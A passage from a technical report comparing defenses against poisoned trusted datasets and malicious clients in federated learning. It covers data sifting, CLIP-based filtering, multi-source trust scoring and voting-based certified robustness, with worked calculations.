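Han and colleagues did not test what happens if some of the 20 "clean" examples are poisoned. The formula suggests that two could be enough to defeat the method. If these two closely resembled the two known poisoned examples, the pairs would cancel out, and similar images would score just under 0.5.

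*Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) describes a way to get a poisoned reference without an expert. The method keeps the half of the data with the lowest loss, where backdoored examples tend to be concentrated, and trains the model to forget the other half. This further raises the share of poisoned examples among those with the lowest loss. The resulting model has learned the backdoor well and can help find the remaining poisoned examples. The method works only if the model learns poisoned examples more easily than clean ones, which is usually true of backdoors but not of flipped labels.

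The SAGE tests also show that discarding Meta-Sift's lowest-ranked images is a poor way to remove poison. Han and colleagues discarded the lowest 1,000, which removed only 24 to 105 of the 500 poisoned images. Removing 1,000 images at random would have caught ten. Meta-Sift is designed to put clean images at the top, not to put all the poison at the bottom, so this is consistent with the earlier results. An operator should keep only the highest-ranked examples.

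### Borrowing a pretrained model

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation*, check labels with CLIP, a public model that measures how well text fits an image. They give each example two scores. The first is high if CLIP gives the label a low probability. The second is the loss of a model trained briefly on the suspect data, which is low if the model learned the example unusually fast. The method drops the fifth of the data with the least likely labels and the fifth with the lowest losses. These groups overlap, so about 70 percent of the data remains.

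The paper suggests that, for certain defenses, "access to only 10% of poisoned data" can work about as well as 5 percent clean data. The 10 percent appears to be the share of a poisoned training dataset that the defender holds and filters first, not the share of the trusted dataset that is poisoned. Most of the attacks poisoned 5 percent of the training data, and the defenses received only the examples that passed the filter. The experiment therefore doesn't contradict Zeng and colleagues' results on contaminated data.

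The results suggest that filtered data can be useful. One repair method left simple backdoors with a 51 percent success rate when it used a small clean dataset, but only 1 percent when it used the filtered data. For I-BAU, switching to the filtered data raised the rate from 17 to 26 percent for the same attacks but lowered it from 30 to 6 percent for more complex ones. The filtered dataset was about 14 times as large as the clean one, which makes the comparison hard to interpret.

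CLIP's main advantage for a root dataset is that it is already trained, so it could check the labels of as few as 100 images. But its accuracy varies widely by task. It recognized 90 percent of CIFAR-10 images, 48 percent of handwritten digits and only 13 percent of house numbers. On house numbers, one backdoor still worked every time after the full defense.

CLIP itself could have a backdoor. Xu and colleagues used a version trained on two billion images from the LAION lists, which are vulnerable to split-view poisoning. They also tested their method with backdoored versions of CLIP, including one with the same trigger and target as the attack, and it still removed the backdoor from the model it was protecting. They attribute this to the second score, which doesn't use CLIP. A server with only 100 examples would have too little data to train the model that this score requires.

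### Sifting before drawing the root dataset

Meta-Sift can't clean a root dataset of 100 examples directly, because it has to train a neural network on the data, and keeping 5 percent would leave only five examples. The operator should first sift a much larger pool and draw the root dataset from the result. At 5 percent, a root dataset of 100 examples would require a pool of 2,000, and a validation dataset of 4,000 would require a pool of 80,000. Even a pool of 2,000 may be too small, since the smallest dataset in Zeng and colleagues' main tests had about 12,500 images.

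Xiao and colleagues vet a larger pool in this way before choosing BR-DRAG's root dataset. They apply confident learning, a technique for finding wrong labels. It typically trains a model on part of the data, uses it to predict labels for the rest, and flags examples where the model confidently predicts a different label from the given one. They also remove duplicates and outliers, then randomly draw the same number of examples from each class.

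They don't report how much poison this process catches. In their corruption tests, they mixed the bad data into the root dataset, so the tests measured the aggregation rule and not the vetting. Confident learning should work well against scattered wrong labels, but it could miss a backdoor if the pool contains enough triggered examples, because the model would learn the trigger from some of them and then predict the attacker's label for the others. Meta-Sift has much better evidence against this kind of attack, though nobody seems to have tested it in a federated system.

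Sifting before drawing the root dataset could matter a great deal in the open call for volunteers, where attackers supplied 34 percent of the 29,800 donated examples. A random root dataset of 100 would contain too much poison to rely on inspection and too few examples to sift. If the server sifted all 29,800 donations first, it could keep about 1,500 and draw the 100 from those. Meta-Sift worked with 40 percent poison, so 34 percent is within its tested range. But if half as many honest users had volunteered, attackers would have supplied just over half of the data, and the method would probably have failed.

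This approach reduces privacy somewhat, because the server has to collect about 300 times as many donated examples as it will use. The loss of privacy is less of a concern with a public dataset.

Drawing equal numbers from each class also prevents an attacker from filling the root dataset with correctly labeled examples of a single class. The operator can then have people check the labels. This check adds little protection against subtle changes to images. Such changes were also harder for Meta-Sift to separate from clean data when it selected a large number of traffic sign images.

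### Attackers who plan for the sifter

An attacker who knows how the server cleans its data can design poisoned examples that won't be removed. Zeng and colleagues tested two such attacks, assuming the attacker had full knowledge of Meta-Sift and access to the entire dataset. The first adds noise to each poisoned image until a model trained on clean data predicts the image's label. The second adds noise until copies of Meta-Sift trained on the original dataset give the image a high weight.

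The noise caused the old copies to select only poisoned images for the target class. But the defender trains Meta-Sift again on the altered dataset, and the new copies selected no poisoned images.

The tests are only partly reassuring because the noise sometimes ruined the attack it was meant to hide. The success rate of Narcissus, a subtle backdoor, fell from 100 percent to 6 percent with the first kind of noise and 10 percent with the second. Excluding those images therefore shows little about whether Meta-Sift can stop a disguised attack that still works. A simpler backdoor with wrong labels provides better evidence, since it kept a success rate of about 90 percent and Meta-Sift still selected none of its images. Neither attack accounted for the retraining, and Zeng and colleagues leave open whether a stronger attack could do so.

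Xu and colleagues tested attacks that hid random parts of the trigger, made it fainter, or combined features of two classes in one image. Some images with weaker triggers escaped the filter, but the backdoors succeeded at most 2.4 percent of the time after the full defense, which also retrains the model to forget the examples it flagged. A server that only filtered its trusted data would lack this second safeguard.

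SAGE relies on poisoned examples resembling one another, so an attacker could try to evade it by making them more varied, though this might make each one less effective. Han and colleagues suggest this attack but did not test it. Keeping the verified examples secret wouldn't prevent it, because the attacker doesn't need to know which ones the server has.

All these attackers wanted to corrupt a model trained on the data. An attacker who wants to distort a federated server's trust scores may not need poisoned examples. They could submit many correctly labeled, very typical pictures of the same few dog breeds, which a sifter might rank above more varied honest pictures. The root dataset would then have the right number of dogs but cover few breeds, and clients with other breeds could get lower trust scores. Removing duplicates would stop only the simplest version of this attack.

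## Combining several sources of trust

The safeguards described so far protect a single trusted dataset, and each misses some poisoned data. An operator can instead collect several trusted datasets in different ways, compute a server update from each, and judge clients against all of these updates. An attacker who corrupts one dataset then controls only one of the updates used to judge clients.

Cao and colleagues suggest, as future work, that the root dataset could contain subsets with different levels of trust, and that the more trusted subsets could have more influence. They don't say how to combine the subsets, and a bad rule can make using several datasets less safe than using one.

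### Three scores for one client

The calculations in this subsection and the next are original to this report. Suppose a company has three root datasets of 100 photos each. Its employees took one set, volunteers donated another, and the third comes from a public dataset. An attacker has corrupted the public set so badly that the server update computed from it points the wrong way. The server gives each client three trust scores, one for each server update.

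An honest client scores 0.42 on the employee set, 0.38 on the volunteer set and 0 on the public set. A malicious client that follows the corrupted data scores 0 on the employee and volunteer sets and 0.90 on the public set.

| Rule for combining the scores | Honest client | Malicious client |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Median | 0.38 | 0 |
| Highest | 0.42 | 0.90 |

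If the server uses the lowest score each client gets from any source, one bad source can exclude every honest client and stop training. If it uses the highest, one bad source can admit attackers and give them more weight than honest clients. Averaging the scores also favors the malicious client here, because a client that copies the corrupted data can score close to 1, while honest clients typically score about 0.4.

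The median works well when the clean sources agree. With one bad source in three, it always lies between the two clean sources' scores, so if those are 0.42 and 0.38, the attacker can change the result by at most 0.04. The attacker has more influence when the clean scores are far apart. Suppose a client's photos show dog breeds that appear in the employee set but not in the volunteer set, and its clean scores are 0.40 and 0. The corrupted source can then put the median anywhere between those two values.

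Weighting the sources by trust helps if the operator ranks them correctly. With weights of 0.6 for the employee set and 0.2 for each of the others, the honest client's average rises to 0.33 and the malicious client's falls to 0.18. If the attacker had corrupted the employee set instead, the malicious client's average would be 0.54 and the honest client's 0.16.

The server also needs a single length for rescaling the clients' updates, and it can use the median length of the three server updates. Averaging the server updates is much riskier. In the one-parameter model at q = 0.95, if every label in the public set is flipped, the average of the three updates is (0.05 + 0.05 − 0.95) / 3 = −0.28, so honest clients score zero. Merging the three datasets into one has the same result.

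Separate datasets offer less protection than a merged one if the attacker can reach more than one of them. At q = 0.95, it takes 16 flipped labels to reverse a merged dataset of 300. Reversing two of the three separate datasets takes six flipped labels in each, or 12 in total.

### How independent the sources are

Suppose each source has a 10 percent chance of being corrupt, independently of the others. The chance that at least two of three are corrupt is

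3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8 percent.

If there is also a 5 percent chance that a shared cause corrupts all the sources at once, the chance that the median fails rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.028, or about 7.7 percent. The table compares this with other arrangements.

| Arrangement | Chance of failure, independent sources | With a 5% shared cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One source | 10% | 14.5% |
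| Three sources, lowest or highest score | 27.1% | 30.7% |
| Three sources, median | 2.8% | 7.7% |
| Five sources, median | 0.9% | 5.8% |

Adding sources can't bring the risk below 5 percent while the shared cause has a 5 percent chance of occurring. Reducing that chance to 1 percent would lower the risk for three sources to 3.8 percent, a larger reduction than adding two more sources would give.

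Trusted datasets that seem independent can share a weakness that is easy to overlook. Two public image datasets may have different names and maintainers but list many of the same web addresses, so an attacker who buys one expired domain can change images in both. The same contractor may label both the employees' and the volunteers' photos, so a dishonest worker there could flip labels in both sets. Two synthetic datasets may come from the same generator with the same hidden instructions. Even if the data comes from unrelated places, one employee may have permission to edit all the files on the server.

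The calculation also assumes that sources are corrupted at random, but an attacker who knows that the server uses the median will target the two sources that are easiest to corrupt. Adding weak sources to a strong one can therefore make the defense less reliable. If the employee set has a 2 percent chance of being corrupt and the volunteer and public sets have 30 percent each, the median fails 9.8 percent of the time, so the company would do better to use the employee set alone.

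### One root dataset per group of clients

Rassou and Gonzalez (2026), in *FoggyTrust*, tested a system with several root datasets, though they designed it to handle clients whose data differ, not corrupted root data. They group clients with similar data and give each group an intermediate server with its own root dataset. Each intermediate server runs FLTrust on its group, and a central server then combines the results. In the simplest version, it averages them.

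The main tests of FoggyTrust had ten groups of ten clients. On CIFAR-10 photographs, FoggyTrust was over 50 percent more accurate than FLTrust under two attacks, though FLTrust did much worse in these tests than Cao and colleagues had reported. In another test, clients had wildlife photos from three African regions. One attack reduced FLTrust's accuracy from 63.8 to 43.0 percent and FoggyTrust's from 64.6 to 60.3 percent. Plain averaging was more accurate than either, with and without an attack.

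Each client in this system is scored against only one root dataset, so the datasets aren't checked against one another. If an attacker corrupts one of them, only one group's scores are affected, but that group's result still goes into the central average. By this report's calculation, that can be enough to reverse training in the one-parameter model. At q = 0.95, nine clean groups each pull the parameter up by 0.05, for a total of 0.45. A tenth group with entirely flipped root labels and at least one malicious client can push it down by 0.95. The model would move backward until q fell to 0.90, as it would with a single root dataset with 10 percent of its labels flipped.

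Using several root datasets also requires collecting more data. Rassou and Gonzalez gave each group 100 examples, so ten groups needed 1,000. When they instead split 100 examples among the ten groups, accuracy on handwritten digits without an attack fell from 96.3 to 78.8 percent.

### Learning from several sources when some are adversarial

Keeping sources separate has a provable advantage over merging them into one dataset. In *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020) consider several sources of equal size and an adversary who knows all the data and the learning method. They prove that even if the adversary replaces a fixed share of the sources with arbitrary data, a learner can come as close as desired to the best possible model, provided that share is below one half and each source has enough examples.

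The learner first filters the sources. It measures the distance between two datasets as the largest difference in average loss that any single model has between them. It keeps a source if that distance is small for at least half of the other sources, then merges the sources it kept and trains normally. A corrupted source can pass only if it is close to at least one clean source, so including it does little harm to the model's average error.

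Ignoring constants and logarithms, and for models of ordinary complexity, the remaining error is at most

1/√(km) + α/√m,

where k is the number of clean sources. The first term is the usual error from learning with all the clean data. The second is the price of the corruption, and it shrinks only if each source gets larger. Konstantinov and colleagues also prove that no method can avoid this limitation entirely. If each source has only a few examples, collecting from thousands of sources doesn't remove the error.

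A learner that merges all the data first has no such guarantee. For any such learner, there is a task with a perfect solution on which the adversary can keep the error rate above α / (8(1 − α)) with a probability of more than 1 in 20, however much data there is. With one bad source in three (α = 1/3), this bound is about 6 percent. An operator therefore loses the guarantee by discarding the record of which examples came from the same source.

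The guarantee is too weak to be useful for typical root datasets. With three sources of 100 examples each, one of them corrupt, and 95 percent confidence, the explicit version of the bound allows an excess error rate of more than 160 percent, even without the terms for model complexity. An error rate can't exceed 100 percent, so the bound guarantees nothing at that size. Bringing the same terms down to 10 percent would take about 26,000 examples per source. (Both figures are this report's calculations.) The bound covers the worst case, and real attacks may be easier to resist.

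The proof also assumes that all the clean sources follow the same distribution. Employees' photos, volunteers' photos and web images would differ even if nobody had tampered with them. The operator would have to accept larger distances between sources, which would make a corrupted source harder to detect.

Backdoors are another problem. If an attacker replaces 5 percent of a source's examples with triggered ones, any model's error rate on that source changes by at most 5 points, so the filter may well accept it. The guarantee still holds because it covers only average error on ordinary data, which doesn't contain the trigger.

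### A little verified data and a lot of untrusted data

In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) study how a small verified dataset can help when most of the other data may be false. They assume that a share r of the untrusted examples is genuine and that the rest can be anything.

If r is one half, the data alone may not show which half is genuine, as in the earlier proof where half the clients reported −1 and half +1. Charikar and colleagues therefore produce a short list of candidate answers, at least one of which is close to the truth. In that example, the list would contain both −1 and +1. A few verified examples are then enough to pick the right candidate, and the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length.

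For estimating an average, their method returns a list of roughly 1/r candidates. The best candidate is within about σ/√r of the true average, ignoring a logarithmic factor, where σ measures the spread of the genuine data in any direction. The method requires at least d/r untrusted examples, where d is the number of values in each example. If the examples were client updates for the 12,810-parameter layer in *Federated Art Chase*, and 40 percent of the clients were honest, the method would require about 32,000 clients.

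The general results require convex loss functions, which have no misleading local minima. Neural networks don't satisfy this condition. Even for a linear classifier, Charikar and colleagues acknowledge that their error bound is essentially vacuous, since a model that gives each class a probability of one half satisfies it. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) explains that earlier methods could produce only rough lists, so the final answer was poor even when the verified data was used to pick the best candidate. That paper studies how to make the lists more accurate. The best way to combine verified and untrusted data had remained an open question.

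Charikar and colleagues assume that the verified data is genuine. If each verified example gets one vote, choosing from a short list of candidate models might still tolerate more corruption than computing an update direction does. In the one-parameter model, suppose the candidates have q values of 0.97 and 0.70, and each example counts as a vote for the candidate that gives its label the higher probability. With ten flipped labels in 100, the better candidate wins by 90 votes to 10. By contrast, six flipped labels are enough to reverse FLTrust's server update at q = 0.95.

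Voting helps much less against a backdoor. Honest and backdoored models do almost equally well on clean examples, so a few triggered examples can decide the result, as they can with accuracy-based scoring.

### Checking the root data against the clients

The clients' own updates can serve as another source of trust. FLEST, which Xiao and colleagues list among recent defenses that use a root dataset, combines FLTrust's trust score with a confidence score based on the clients. The server sorts the client updates into clusters and assumes that the largest cluster is honest. It calculates a client's confidence score in the same way as a trust score, but compares the client's update with that cluster's average. The final score is

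γ × trust score + (1 − γ) × confidence score.

In every round, the server recalculates γ from two averages, one of the middle half of the trust scores and one of the middle half of the confidence scores. If most trust scores are low, the server relies more on the clients. FLEST assumes that fewer than half of the clients are malicious.

This works well when the root data is correctly labeled but lopsided. In a test on handwritten digits with 80 percent of the root examples from one class, FLEST was 94 percent accurate under an attack designed against the trimmed mean, only 1 point lower than with balanced root data. Under an attack optimized against FLTrust, FLEST's accuracy was 41 percent higher than FLTrust's. The average γ was about 60 to 80 percent when the root data was nearly balanced and 20 to 50 percent when it was very lopsided.

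None of these tests used poisoned root data. FLEST should withstand fully reversed trust scores if most clients are honest, because most scores would then be zero and the server would follow the clients. But the method can't distinguish a corrupted root dataset from a malicious majority.

Suppose six of ten clients agree with one another and have trust scores of 0, while the other four have trust scores of 0.4. There are two explanations:

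- The root data is clean, and the six clients are malicious.
- The root data is corrupted, the six clients are honest, and the other four are malicious clients that follow the corrupted data.

The server receives the same numbers in both cases. FLTrust favors the four clients, which is right only if the root data is clean, while FLEST leans toward the six, which is right only if the root data is corrupted. FLEST therefore protects against corrupted root data partly by giving up FLTrust's resistance to a malicious majority.

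When sources of trust disagree, something else has to settle the disagreement. In *CoSIFL* (2025), clients can raise an alarm if they think the shared model is unsafe. The server then compares the accuracy of those clients with that of the silent ones, and dismisses the alarm if the silent clients are more accurate. Measuring accuracy requires labeled examples, so an attacker who had corrupted those examples could win the dispute.

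An attacker who controls both the root data and most of the clients can keep the trust and confidence scores from disagreeing. If sevens are labeled as ones in the root data and six of ten clients have learned the same error, those six get high scores on both measures. The four honest clients then look like the attackers, and comparing the two scores only reinforces the server's mistake.

A small dataset from an unrelated source could expose this attack, but not if the server takes a majority vote among the three sources, because the root data and the clients would form the majority. The operator would have to stop training and investigate whenever the extra dataset disagrees with the other two sources, for example by manually relabeling the root examples on which they differ. However, an attacker who corrupted only the extra dataset could then keep interrupting training.

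### Defenses that trust the first rounds

Some defenses use no server data, so they have no root dataset to poison, but they need another source of trust. *GShield* (Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2025) relies on the start of training, which it assumes is free of malicious clients.

During these "safe rounds", the server splits the clients into two clusters by the cosine similarity of their gradients for the model's last layer. It treats the larger, denser cluster as normal and records the mean μ and standard deviation σ of that cluster's similarity scores. In later rounds, it accepts a client with similarity score s only if |s − μ| / σ is below a cutoff.

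Sameera and colleagues tested this with 50 clients, half of which took part in each round. Between 5 and 25 percent of the clients were malicious and flipped the labels of one class, starting after 5, 10 or 15 safe rounds. In the hardest test on one network-traffic dataset, with 25 percent malicious clients and five safe rounds, the model still recognized 77 percent of the examples in the attacked class. With four other defenses, including Krum and the median, it recognized less than 1 percent. The difference was much smaller on clothing images, where the model recognized 92 percent, compared with 81 to 89 percent with the other defenses. More safe rounds didn't always help, and on the same network-traffic data, recognition of the attacked class fell to 62 percent with 15 safe rounds.

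An attacker who takes part in the safe rounds can corrupt the record of normal behavior, much as poisoned examples corrupt a root dataset. Suppose, for illustration, that honest clients have similarity scores averaging 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the server accepts scores within two standard deviations of the mean, from 0.70 to 0.90. It would reject malicious clients with scores around 0.60. But if these clients made up a fifth of the cluster during the safe rounds, the mean would fall to 0.76 and the standard deviation would rise to about 0.09. The server would then accept scores as low as 0.57.

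An operator could make the assumption more realistic by running the safe rounds only on employees' devices, though honest employees may have less varied data than the public. Normal behavior may also change as the model improves. Sameera and colleagues suggest updating the record during training, which could let attackers shift it gradually. They leave this to future work, along with attackers who collude or adapt to the defense.

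### Voting among several models

Cao, Jia and Gong (2021), in *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients*, assume instead that the number of malicious clients is limited. They train many global models, each on a small random group of clients, and decide every prediction by a vote across the models. A malicious client can affect only the models whose groups include it.

With n clients, m of them malicious, and groups of k, the share of possible groups with no malicious client is

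C(n − m, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k clients from n. In the worst case, every model whose group includes a malicious client changes its vote from the winning label to the runner-up. The prediction is therefore safe if the winner's original lead, as a share of all votes, is more than twice the share of groups with a malicious client.

In the main test, 500 groups of ten clients, drawn from a pool of 1,000, each trained a model on handwritten digits. With 20 malicious clients, about 18 percent of the possible groups include at least one, so the winning label needs a lead of about 37 percentage points. Cao, Jia and Gong could guarantee an accuracy of at least 88 percent, whatever the malicious clients did. (The guarantee has a 0.1 percent chance of being wrong, because they trained models for only a sample of the possible groups.) For a single model trained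 with plain averaging, the guaranteed accuracy is zero with even one malicious client.

The guarantee disappeared at 61 malicious clients, or 6.1 percent. Training more models would help only a little, because with 67 malicious clients, more than half of all possible groups of ten include at least one, and no lead is large enough for the guarantee to hold. At the earlier price of 10 cents per phone check, 67 false accounts would cost less than $7. Smaller groups tolerate more attackers but produce less accurate models. In a test on recognizing people's activities from phone sensors, with 30 clients in groups of two, the guarantee disappeared at nine malicious clients, or 30 percent.

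FLTrust resisted much larger shares of malicious clients, but only with clean root data. An operator could combine the two approaches, since the voting guarantee holds for any method of training the individual models. However, if every model used the same poisoned root dataset or started from the same backdoored model, they could all make the same mistake, and voting would not correct it.

Training a separate model with each root dataset would avoid this. The company in the earlier example could train three models with FLTrust, one with each set of photos, and let them vote on predictions. If only the public set contained a backdoor, the other two models could outvote the one it affected. The company also wouldn't need to combine trust scores or lengths during training. However, this approach would require three times as much training and would still depend on two of the three sources being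 clean.
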